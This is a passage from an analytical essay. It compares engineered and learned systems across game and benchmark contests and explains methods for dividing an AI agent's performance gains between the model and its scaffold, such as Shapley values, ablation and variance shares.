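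Comparing whole versions, by contrast, gives the network too much credit. Doggers puts the September 2020 release about 130 Elo points above Stockfish 11 in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. But in the release notes, Stockfish's developers credited the network together with "associated tuning of the engine as a whole", and they had also made months of unrelated improvements. Larry Kaufman, who worked on the rival program Komodo, guessed in the forum thread *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020) that the old version would need to run three to four times as fast to match the new one. If he was right, the release as a whole had a compute-equivalent gain of three to four.

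The first test of the swap may have understated the network's contribution, because developers had spent years tuning the search around the hand-written function. But the test only pitted versions of Stockfish against each other, and a gain measured that way can be smaller against other opponents. The test also did not measure the search's contribution, because both versions used it.

### Chess: the hybrid that won

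For a while, the best version of Stockfish used both the network and the hand-written evaluation function. The programming reference page *Stockfish NNUE* describes a patch from later in August 2020 that called the network only when the two sides had fairly equal material and used the hand-written function otherwise. The patch made the program up to 10% faster and added about 20 Elo points. In a lopsided position a rough judgement is probably good enough, so the time is better spent searching. The developers removed the hand-written function in version 16.1 (2024).

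Human chess knowledge may have entered the network anyway. It was first trained on millions of positions evaluated by moderately deep searches, and the program that ran those searches judged positions by hand-written rules. Later networks learned from Leela, and Stockfish's developers credit a collaboration with the Leela team for part of the improvement in version 14. For version 19, released in September 2026, the developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network.

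Stockfish has won every TCEC final since May 2020. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* counts twelve titles in a row up to April 2026. Leela lost ten of those twelve finals and came closest in 2023, when it won 23 games and lost 27. Stockfish won the most recent final 59–41 against Reckless, a newer program that, like Stockfish, combines a conventional search with a small neural evaluation.

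Stockfish used a learned evaluation in eleven of its twelve title wins, in later years one trained partly on data from its rival. Only the first win therefore supports the claim, sometimes made about this run, that old-fashioned engineering still beats neural networks. Chess supports Sutton's view of hand-written knowledge, which disappeared from the leading program within about six years of Leela's first release. Hand-written search has survived, as his essay would suggest. Other changes also improved Stockfish. Its developers calculate that it gained about 80 Elo points a year between 2016 and 2021, so the switch to a learned evaluation was worth a little over one year of typical progress.

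### StarCraft: a lead that has not ended

StarCraft: Brood War is a strategy game from 1998 in which players gather resources, build armies and fight on a map they can only partly see. Players all act at the same time, so a program that takes too long to choose an action falls behind. AIIDE, an academic conference on AI in games, has run a yearly contest for StarCraft programs, called bots, since 2010. Each bot plays every other bot many times, and the bot with the highest win rate takes first place.

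Hand-written bots have dominated the AIIDE StarCraft contest. Its contest history lists Overmind as the first winner, followed by Skynet in 2011 and 2012, UAlbertaBot in 2013 and ICEBot in 2014.

Learned entries came closest to winning in 2018, when CherryPi, a bot from Facebook's research group, came second. It had finished sixth of 28 the year before, with a win rate of 69%, according to the organisers' slides from AIIDE (2017). CherryPi was a large hand-written bot in which a neural network chose the overall plan. MIT Technology Review's *An old-fashioned AI has won a StarCraft shootout* reports that another machine-learning entry came third and that both lost to SAIDA, whose rules people had coded by hand.

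None of the top three from 2018 appears among the first five in the results from AIIDE (2019), probably because they did not enter again. Locutus, fourth the year before, won with a 90% win rate. Stardust won in 2021 with 96%, or 1,291 of its 1,350 games, in the results published by Memorial University, which hosts the contest. BananaBrain won in 2022 and again in 2023, when it finished just ahead of Stardust, 84.5% to 83.4%, according to *AIIDE 2023*.

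Hand-written bots stayed on top for at least 13 years while computing became far cheaper. This looks like the best evidence against Sutton's argument, but it is limited because the contest compares only the programs that people enter. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar, a neural network that learned first from human games and then by playing copies of itself, ranked above 99.8% of human players at StarCraft II, the sequel. DeepMind trained it with far more computing than a hobbyist could afford and never entered a version in the Brood War contest. The hand-written lead may have lasted partly because the organisations that could have ended it were not interested.

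The hand-written bots also improved. Steamhammer, a bot that its author has revised continually since 2016, won between 49% and 61% of its games in every AIIDE contest from 2019 to 2025, according to its *tournament history*, so its opponents were improving about as fast as it was. Some of the bots also learn a little. Steamhammer, for example, records which opening moves have worked against each opponent and adjusts its choices during the tournament.

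Language models have not yet caught up with the best bots. In Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench*, the models play the game themselves, and after 171 matches none had got beyond beginner level. They are too slow. The best system, which ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at very high reasoning effort, won all 18 of its matches against other models but made only about 13 actions a minute, compared with hundreds for expert humans.

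A model can avoid the problem of speed by writing a bot instead. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave each of nine models an hour to write one. Each model started with a bot that could only mine, the source code of three demonstration bots, a combat simulator and a map analyser. It could play practice games against strong opponents but had no internet access. Each model made five attempts, and every finished bot played 18 games against each of 13 opponents. GPT-6 Astra, again the best, won 7% of its games against Stardust, BananaBrain and PurpleWave, the strongest bots written by people.

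The 7% figure compares an hour of work with years of it, so it is weak evidence of what a model could write in a month. The bots are also hard to classify, because they consist of rules and search procedures, like any hand-engineered system, but a learned system wrote the code. The distinction is blurring in the main contest as well. Scott (2026), in *Steamhammer*, notes that the bot's latest version plays better but has a lower rating in one of its two modes, because rival bots have improved rapidly in recent months. Scott suspects that their developers are using AI to write code. If so, bots built from rules and search could keep their lead in StarCraft while people do less and less of the engineering.

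### NetHack: from about 7% to a win

A hand-written bot called BotHack won an older version of NetHack around 2015. It relied partly on pudding farming, which means repeatedly splitting a monster and killing the copies for the items they leave. Neither AutoAscend nor any other entry in the 2021 NetHack Challenge came close to finishing the game, and early in 2026 language models still seemed far from it. They were usually tested on BALROG, a set of games for language models. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG*, the NetHack score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level that the character reaches. The best models scored about 7%.

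GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on 21 September 2026, playing a dwarven Valkyrie on a public server in a game of 37,140 turns (Kenny, 2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*). It was the model's third attempt, and the first had come fairly close. As far as Kenny could find out, no language-model agent had won before. In November, the software-testing company Antithesis announced its own win in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026).

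In January, Kenny had written a scaffold by hand, tried several models in it and seen them do poorly, and was convinced that a carefully handcrafted scaffold was the way to win. For the successful run, Astra wrote its own scaffold, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. The scaffold added some structure to the text on the screen, let the model send several actions at once, used ordinary code for the tedious parts and kept the model's notes in files. Much of AutoAscend's hand-written code did similar jobs.

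The win fits Sutton's pattern in that a general method replaced years of game-specific programming. But the agent still relied on human knowledge. It could consult reference material during play, including NetHack's source code, so hand-written rules no longer had the advantage they had in 2021 in using written advice.

Both the model and the scaffold changed between the 7% result and the win, so the jump does not measure how much the models improved during the year. BALROG uses a standard scaffold in which a model receives a text description of the game and answers with an action, whereas Kenny's agent could build its own tools and look things up. The comparison with AutoAscend is also loose, because AutoAscend had to play randomly assigned characters, while Astra had three tries with one of the strongest. One win in three attempts shows that the agent can finish the game, but not how often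 it would win or whether it could win with a weaker character such as a Tourist.

### Driving, drones and forecasting

In the nuPlan driving simulator, hybrids have narrowly overtaken PDM-Closed, the hand-engineered planner behind the winning entry of 2023. *PLUTO* (Cheng, Chen and Chen, 2024) reported the first planner with a learned core to score higher in closed-loop driving, by a fraction of a point. The planner's lead depended on a final step of hand-written code that simulated the network's candidate plans and scored them, much as PDM-Closed does with its own. Without that step, PLUTO scored about 89, compared with about 93 for PDM-Closed.

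The learned planners of 2023 were trained only to imitate human drivers. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) instead trained a network with reinforcement learning in the simulator, using a simple reward for completing the route and penalties for breaking rules. After 500 million training steps, it scored about 91 in both reactive and non-reactive traffic. PDM-Closed still leads by a point or two, but in 2023 it led the best learned planner that Dauner and colleagues tested by 20 points. Most of that earlier gap therefore seems to have come from imitation rather than from learning itself.

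Drone racing has moved further toward learned systems, which gradually took over the steering while some hand-written code for estimating position remained. In 2019, a team from Delft University of Technology won the AlphaPilot contest for self-flying drones using a neural network to find the gates and conventional code to work out the drone's position and steer it. A professional human pilot then flew the course in about half the time. By 2023, the University of Zurich's Swift, steered by a network trained with reinforcement learning, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. In 2025, Delft's entry beat human pilots at a race in Abu Dhabi with a network that sent commands straight to the motors. These races differed in their courses, drones and rules, so they show a trend across events more than a repeat of the same contest.

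Engineered methods seem to have lost their lead quickly in the M competitions, a series of forecasting contests that Spyros Makridakis began in the 1980s. The M4 contest of 2018 asked for forecasts of 100,000 series of numbers, such as sales and economic indicators. All six purely machine-learning entries did worse than a simple average of three standard statistical formulas. The winner, by Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined one of those formulas with a neural network. Two years later, the winner of M5 averaged the forecasts of several models that were entirely learned except for their human-designed inputs. Each model was a long sequence of decision trees, with each tree fitted to correct the errors of the ones before it.

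But the task had also changed. The M4 series were mostly unrelated to one another, and many were short. M5 used daily sales from Walmart, along with prices and holidays. This data suited machine learning much better because a model could apply what it learned from one product or shop to others. Nobody ran the M5 winner on the M4 data as part of the contest, so we can't tell from the two results how much of the reversal came from better methods and how much from more suitable data.

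### How long the leads lasted

| Case | Engineered lead | Reversal | New leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997 to 2019 | 2019, unsettled until August 2020 | Hybrid: hand-written search, learned evaluation |
| StarCraft (AIIDE) | 2010 to at least 2023 | None | None |
| NetHack | 2021 | 2026 | Hybrid: language model with a scaffold that it wrote |
| nuPlan | 2023 | 2024, by a fraction of a point | Hybrid: learned plans, hand-written final check |
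| Drone racing | 2019, with learned vision | 2023 | Hybrid: learned steering, some hand-written position tracking |
| M4 and M5 | 2018, over purely learned entries | 2020, on a different task | Learned, with hand-designed inputs |

Hybrids took the lead in four of the five reversals. The exception was M5, where the task also changed most. In these contests, the first hand-written parts to be replaced were usually judgements that are hard to put into rules, such as how good a chess position is or how hard to bank a drone. Search, position tracking and final checks stayed hand-written longer. A forecaster who asks only when learning will beat engineering may therefore miss the more likely event, in which someone puts a learned part into the engineered system and keeps the rest.

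The table is also a biased sample. People remember chess because the lead changed hands, and such reversals prompt articles and follow-up tests. A contest that hand-written programs win every year gets little attention outside its own community, and many contests stop before a reversal could happen. The NetHack Challenge ran only in 2021. The hand-written programs' lead has an end date in the table only because enthusiasts kept trying to beat the game after the organisers had moved on.

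This bias can change a forecast greatly. In NetHack, nuPlan, drone racing and the M competitions, the reversal came five, one, four and two years after the engineered lead began, an average of three years. Adding chess, with 22 years between Deep Blue's win and Leela's first title, and StarCraft, with at least 13, raises the average to almost eight. That average is still too low because the StarCraft lead had not ended. The starting dates are also questionable. Counting from BotHack's win would move the start of the NetHack lead from 2021 to around 2015. Statistical formulas had led in forecasting long before 2018, and counting from the first M competition would make that lead almost forty years long instead of two.

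## How to divide credit between a model and its scaffold

Both the model and the scaffold changed between the NetHack scores of about 7% early in 2026 and the win that September. Measuring how much each contributed would take two more tests, one of the new model in the old scaffold and one of the old model in the new.

Even with all four results, there is more than one way to divide the credit. Suppose the four tests gave these (invented) success rates:

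| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 30% |
| New model | 35% | 60% |

Changing both parts raises the score by 40 points.

### Why the order matters

If a developer upgrades the model first, the score rises from 20% to 35%, and the new scaffold then raises it to 60%. The model gets credit for 15 points and the scaffold for 25. If the developer upgrades the scaffold first, the score rises from 20% to 30%, and the new model then raises it to 60%. The scaffold then gets credit for 10 points and the model for 30. The model's share of the 40-point gain therefore depends on the order of the upgrades.

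The 15-point difference is the interaction. Write $v$ for the score, $M$ for the new model and $S$ for the new scaffold, with $v(\emptyset)$ as the score when both parts are old. Then

$$I = v(MS) - v(M) - v(S) + v(\emptyset) = 60 - 35 - 30 + 20 = 15.$$

If the two changes had worked independently, the new model and new scaffold together would have scored 45%. The other 15 points come from the interaction between them, perhaps because the new scaffold returns detailed error messages that only the new model can use. An interaction can also be negative, for example when the new model already does unprompted what the new scaffold would make it do.

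Each order matches a decision someone might face. Publishing the new scaffold improves the performance available to users by 10 points if only the old model exists, and by 25 if the new model is already out. Someone deciding whether to publish needs the figure for their situation rather than an average of the two.

Interactions are hard to measure because the calculation combines the random errors of four tests. With 100 separate tasks in each test, the standard error of the interaction in this example would be about 9 points, so an experiment could easily fail to distinguish a true interaction of 15 points from zero. Using the same tasks in all four tests usually helps. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that the gap between two Claude models tripled when the scaffold showed them worked examples. But that comparison used only 15 tasks, and the score changed from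 11 tasks to 13 when one of the tests was repeated with identical settings, so the tripling may be mostly noise.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. The participants join one at a time, and each receives the average of what it adds on joining, taken over every possible order. In the example, the model gets $(15+30)/2 = 22.5$ points and the scaffold gets $(10+25)/2 = 17.5$, which add up to the full 40.

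For a system with a set $N$ of $n$ parts, the Shapley value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big],$$

where $C$ is a group of other parts and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly that group comes before $i$. The calculation needs a score for every combination of parts, so two parts take four tests, five take 32 and ten take 1,024.

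In *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues list four properties that only the Shapley value satisfies together. The credits add up to the total score. A part that never changes the score gets no credit. Two parts that always make the same difference get equal credit. If evaluators add two performance measures together, each part's credit on the combined measure is the sum of its credits on the two.

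Because of the equal-credit property, the model and the scaffold each get half of the 15-point interaction, 7.5 points, on top of what they add alone. This split is a convention about fairness. No experiment could show that the model caused 7.5 of the 15 points, because none of the 15 appears without both parts.

The Shapley value is informative only when it divides the change in score from one working system to another. Suppose someone uses it to divide the whole 60% instead. A model without a scaffold can't act, and a scaffold without a model has nothing to choose its actions, so each scores zero alone. The Shapley value then gives 30 points to each, and it would split the score evenly for any other model and scaffold too.

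Calling everything outside the model "the scaffold" can hide other causes of an agent's success. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) notes that extra guidance, more computing during the attempt and chances to repair mistakes can all change an agent's success rate. If the new scaffold also tripled the token budget, some of its 17.5 points are due to the larger budget. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* proposes that developers report outside knowledge as a third category, alongside the model and the scaffold. The agent that won NetHack had such knowledge because it could read the game's source code.

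### Percentage points or log-odds

The size of the interaction depends on the scale. Statisticians often convert a success rate $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero at 50% and has no upper or lower limit. The four scores become −1.39, −0.62, −0.85 and 0.41.

| | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 40 | 1.79 |
| Model, changed first or second | 15 or 30 | 0.77 or 1.25 |
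| Scaffold, changed first or second | 10 or 25 | 0.54 or 1.02 |
| Interaction | 15 (38% of the gain) | 0.49 (27%) |
| Shapley value, model | 22.5 (56%) | 1.01 (56%) |
| Shapley value, scaffold | 17.5 (44%) | 0.78 (44%) |

The interaction falls from 38% to 27% of the gain, though no test result has changed. The Shapley shares barely change here, but they can change more in other cases.

Percentages distort comparisons near the ends of the scale. If two changes each raise a score from 80% to 95%, together they can't raise it to 110%, so their measured interaction will be negative however well they work together. On the log-odds scale, going from 94% to 99% is about nine times as large a step as going from 50% to 55%. That makes sense if the remaining tasks are much harder, but someone who only wants to know how many more tasks the agent will complete should use percentages.

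A suitable change of scale could remove the interaction in the example, because the new scaffold helps both models and the new model does better in both scaffolds. No change of scale can remove a reversal, in which one scaffold is better for one model and worse for another. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. A scaffold from the company EPAM gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, and GPT-4o one of its worst, 26%.

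Bulut also tested how well each scale predicts new combinations, using 36 entries whose AI model and scaffold had each appeared in the data, but never together. Adding average effects in percentage points gave predictions that were off by 13.7 points on average. A statistical model that adds effects in log-odds was off by 7.4 points. This favours log-odds, but not conclusively, because the statistical model also pulls poorly measured effects toward the average, which helps on any scale. Guessing the average of the same AI model's other scores did just as well, with an average error of 7.2 points.

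### Removal tests

Researchers often remove one part at a time from a finished system, which they call ablation. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) defines a part's contribution as the full system's score minus its score when that part is missing or replaced with a neutral substitute. In the two-by-two example, going back to the old model lowers the score by 30 points, and going back to the old scaffold lowers it by 25. These contributions add up to 55 points, more than the total gain of 40, because both include the interaction between the new model and the new scaffold.

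When parts can replace each other, removal tests err in the opposite direction, giving each part too little credit. Suppose a bug-finding system runs a fuzzer and a language model side by side, and each finds the same 30 bugs. Removing either one loses no bugs, so a removal test gives each zero credit, even though removing both would lose all 30. The Shapley value gives them 15 each. Atlantis, which won the AI Cyber Challenge with eight patching agents, might have lost very little if any one of them had been removed.

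Biologists face the same problem with genes and neurons. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* describes disabling many combinations of them and calculating Shapley values from the results.

### Crediting solvers in algorithm contests

Fréchette and colleagues applied the method to contests for SAT solvers, programs that look for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. They treated each contest's entrants as one team and scored it by the number of formulas that at least one member solved, with a small bonus for speed.

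*Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time* (Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example with three formulas and four solvers, here called A to D.

| Solver | Year | Formulas solved | Score alone | Loss if removed | Shapley value | Temporal Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2016 | 1 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2015 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 2015 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
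| D | 2017 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Solver A has the best score alone, but D is the only solver the team couldn't replace. The Shapley value reflects both facts by dividing the point for each formula equally among the solvers that can solve it.

The Shapley value rewards solvers with unusual strengths. In one track of the 2013 contest, a solver called minipure came third from last on its own but had the second-highest Shapley value. It solved fewer formulas than most of its rivals, but more of them were ones that few others could solve.

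The temporal Shapley value in the last column counts only orders that match the years the solvers appeared. A gets nothing, because B and C could already solve both of its formulas. On the random-formula tracks from 2007 to 2014, restricting the orders this way moved dimetheus, a 2014 solver, from first place to ninth and gnovelty+, a 2007 solver, from 18th to first. But because the record starts in 2007, that year's solvers also get credit for every formula that earlier programs could have solved.

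If the new model in the two-by-two example came out before the new scaffold, the same rule would give the model 15 points and the scaffold 25. This is a good way to describe who advanced the field and when, but it doesn't show that the scaffold is the more powerful part, since the reverse release order would have given the model 30 points.

### Crediting the components of a scaffold

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) calculates Shapley values for five components of a scaffold. Four are prompt instructions to plan, keep notes of what the agent has learned (memory), reason in a fixed format, and review each step (reflection). The fifth, tool use, gives the model instructions for searching and looking things up. Liu ran all 32 combinations of these components with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. HotpotQA requires combining facts from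 several articles, and GSM8K consists of school math problems. Scores on both run from 0 to 1.

| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

On HotpotQA, the agent scored 0.047 with none of the components and 0.210 with all five. Tool use gets more credit than that entire gain, because planning and memory get negative credit. Liu reports that tool use accounts for 70% of the total, but Liu ignored the minus signs when adding up the credits.

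The tool-use component also included the instruction for submitting a final answer, so some of its credit isn't for using tools. Every combination without the component lacked that instruction, and Liu acknowledges that this partly explains the very low scores without tools.

A component can also help in some combinations and hurt in others, which can't be seen from its average contribution. Structured reasoning had a Shapley value of 0.028 on HotpotQA, but adding it to tool use alone lowered the score by about 0.07, while adding it to tool use, planning and reflection raised the score by about 0.09. These figures come from a single run, and none of the largest reversals was individually significant after Liu corrected for the number of comparisons. There is stronger evidence that using more components can lower the score. Over ten runs, tool use alone averaged 0.233, while all five components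 together averaged 0.177.

Liu finds that a formula with one fixed contribution per component explains 92% of the variation among the 32 scores, and concludes that developers can assess components separately. But tool use alone explains about 86%, so the good fit is weak evidence about the other four components. Their effects can also change with the model. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the small model's score by 0.072 and raised a larger Llama model's score by the same amount, though these were again single runs.

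Shapley values can also divide a gain from training. In *CO-GRAFT*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) studied models trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions with a search engine. They split the agent's work into four parts (reasoning, deciding whether to search, writing queries and giving the final answer) and tested all 16 ways of assigning those parts to the trained and untrained versions of a model. For one model, which gained 22.7 points from training, 38% of the credit went to giving the final answer. Under more lenient scoring, that share fell to −5%, because training had mainly taught this part of the agent to present answers in the required format. The definition of success can therefore affect the division of credit even more than the choice of scale.

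### Shares of variance

With many models and scaffolds, researchers usually report how much of the variation in scores goes with each. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, set out the calculation for a design in which every model runs in every scaffold several times. They write each score as

$$y_{ms\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_s + \gamma_{ms} + \varepsilon_{ms\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far model $m$ lies above or below it, $\beta_s$ is the same for scaffold $s$, $\gamma_{ms}$ is the interaction and $\varepsilon_{ms\sigma}$ is the variation in repeated run $\sigma$. Squaring each term and adding it up over all the runs gives its share of the variance.

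In the two-by-two example, the overall average is 36.25%. The two models' averages lie 11.25 points above and below it, the two scaffolds' averages lie 8.75 points above and below it, and the interaction moves each score by 3.75 points. Squaring these distances and dividing each by their total gives the model 58% of the variance, the scaffold 35% and the interaction just over 6%. The interaction made up 38% of the gain in percentage points. Its share is much smaller here because the method spreads the 15 points over four scores before squaring. A small interaction share therefore doesn't mean that a particular pairing adds little.

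These shares depend heavily on which systems the researchers include. Suppose they add a much weaker third model that scores 2% in both scaffolds. The model's share rises to 85% and the scaffold's falls to 8%, even though the scaffolds and the original four scores haven't changed. A statement such as "scaffolds account for 8% of performance" therefore applies only to the systems compared.

Bulut finds that across 166 public entries on SWE-bench Verified, models account for 53% of the variance in ability (measured in log-odds), scaffolds for 38% and particular model-scaffold pairs for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, so the models' share is hard to separate from the scaffolds'. Among the 35 entries where every model appears in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold has at least two models, the shares are 81% for models, 14% for scaffolds and 5% for pairs.

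The scaffold's share fell mainly because the models in the smaller group differ more from one another. The variance among models tripled, from 1.66 to 5.11, while the variance among scaffolds fell only from 1.19 to 0.85. The estimate from the smaller group is also very uncertain, and the scaffold's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) likewise repeated its analysis with one combination of benchmark and scaffold removed at a time, and found that the scaffold's effect was among the least stable results.

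Researchers also have to decide whether to credit the interaction between model and scaffold to the model or to the scaffold, and the two choices are equally reasonable. Wang and colleagues credit it to the scaffold, which brings the scaffold's share to about a quarter of the variance in their experiment.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a model's training compute would have to grow to raise its score as much as the scaffold does. Suppose the two models in the example belong to the same family, the new one took ten times as much compute to train, and each tenfold increase raises scores by the same amount, which is 15 points in the old scaffold. The new scaffold's gain then depends on the model. It adds 10 points to the old model, a gain of $10^{10/15}$, or about 5, and 25 points to the new model, a gain of $10^{25/15}$, or about 46.

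The larger figure is also fragile because it comes from extrapolating the trend well past the largest model tested. If scores rise steadily in log-odds instead of percentage points, the figure drops from 46 to about 22.

Davidson and colleagues mention another definition that sounds equivalent, which is how much less training a model would need with the new scaffold to reach the same score. In the example, the new model scores 35% in the old scaffold, and under the same assumptions, a model with about a seventh of its training compute would score 35% in the new one. The new model's gain is therefore a factor of 46 by the first definition and about 7 by the second, so anyone publishing a figure needs to say which definition they used.

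The measure fails when extra training barely helps. If no amount of training would let a model do a task without tools, the gain from adding tools is infinite or meaningless. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no estimates for many agent scaffolds, and suggested comparing one scaffold with another, as in this example. They also warned against multiplying the gains of several enhancements, because they suspected the combined gain was much smaller than the product.

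Some forecasts express post-training enhancements as a multiplier on training compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that larger training runs and more efficient training methods together increase effective training compute more than tenfold a year, and that post-training enhancements raise this to more than thirtyfold. A single multiplier treats these enhancements as if they made the model better at everything, but they often help with only a few kinds of task.

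### Chollet's argument that developers can buy skill

All these methods divide up a score, but François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a score by itself doesn't measure intelligence. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks are from earlier ones.

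On this view, developers can make a program skilled at a task without making it better at handling new ones. They can build in knowledge, as when an engineer works out how to solve one kind of IQ puzzle and writes the solution down as a program. The intelligence is the engineer's, and the program can't solve anything else. Or they can supply enormous amounts of training data. Chollet imagines a program with a table that lists a good action for each of a vast number of situations. In a new situation, the program looks up the most similar entry. With unlimited data, it could master any video game, but it would have almost no ability to handle anything different.

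OpenAI Five beat top human players at the strategy game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

The argument applies equally to hand-engineered and learned systems. AutoAscend's programmers gave it NetHack skill with rules from the players' wiki, and Kakao Brain gave its networks some by training each for 10 billion steps. The argument also limits what we can conclude from the two-by-two example. Dividing the credit shows which part of the system has the skill but not how that part acquired it, so the new model's 22.5 points might reflect a better ability to learn or just training data that resembled the test.

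Some critics accept the distinction but doubt the definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether efficient learning covers everything people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC, Chollet's set of abstract puzzles for testing learning, may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

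For someone assessing danger, only the skill matters. A program with a thousand stored attacks learns nothing, but it can still do serious damage to anyone who hasn't installed the relevant patches. Chollet himself accepts that task performance is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can break into a certain kind of network should therefore test the complete agent and count every success, however its developers obtained the skill.

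The reply is right about harm from attacks like those in the test, but it works less well when defenders can respond. They can patch the flaws behind all thousand stored attacks, much as players learned to beat OpenAI Five, and the program would then be useless until someone added new ones. An agent that can study an unfamiliar system and find a new attack would remain dangerous. A test that uses only known flaws could give both the same score, so evaluators also need to include targets that neither the model nor the scaffold's developers have seen before.

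## Experiments that cross several models with several scaffolds

To divide credit between models and scaffolds, researchers need to run several models in several scaffolds. A number of groups did this in 2025 and 2026, with conflicting results. Some found almost no difference in success between scaffolds, while one study of general-assistant tasks found a difference of up to 28 points for a single model.

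### METR's comparison of time horizons

One of the smallest effects comes from METR, a research group that tests AI agents. METR summarises an agent's ability as its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR runs an agent on tasks of many lengths and fits the curve

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

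where $t$ is the expert's time on a task, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance of success is 50%. An agent with a time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

METR normally uses two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. In February 2026, METR compared these scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. It then resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold performed better.

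With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, almost an exact tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe. Neither difference is significant by the usual standard, which requires a figure below 2.5% or above 97.5%.

The budgets were 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. METR worried that Claude Code might need more, because its results were still improving as it approached the limit. A second run with 32 million tokens barely changed the time horizon.

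These results show that the companies' scaffolds were not much better than METR's, but scaffolds could still matter. METR's preliminary tests suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so each company's scaffold was compared with the stronger of METR's two for that model. Claude Code and Codex are also mostly used with a person checking in, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. METR thinks that small changes, such as prompts telling the agent not to give up early, could moderately improve both scaffolds.

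### Coding tests in which cost changed more than success

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks.

| Scaffold | Solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
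| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

Success rates differ by at most 8 points between scaffolds, while token use differs by a factor of about 40. Both figures should be read with caution. Eight points is four tasks out of 50, and the true gap between Goose and OpenCode on MiniMax could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 18 points.

The fortyfold gap in tokens is probably overstated. Goose's total for Qwen is about 750 tokens per turn. A model normally receives its instructions and the record so far on every turn, which would take far more than that, so Goose's count probably omits some of the text. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes of the gap, though they consider the ratio robust. OpenHands and OpenCode count tokens the same way, and their totals differ by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8.

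A larger study found a similar pattern. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro, leaving 642. They then ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on all the remaining tasks. The simplest scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

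| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

Across individual attempts, the choice of model accounts for 2.7% of the variance in success and the choice of scaffold for 0.3%. Most of the rest comes from differences between tasks and from variation between attempts at the same task. Token use again varied more between scaffolds than success did, at least for one model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, but GLM-5.3's figure was about the same in all three scaffolds.

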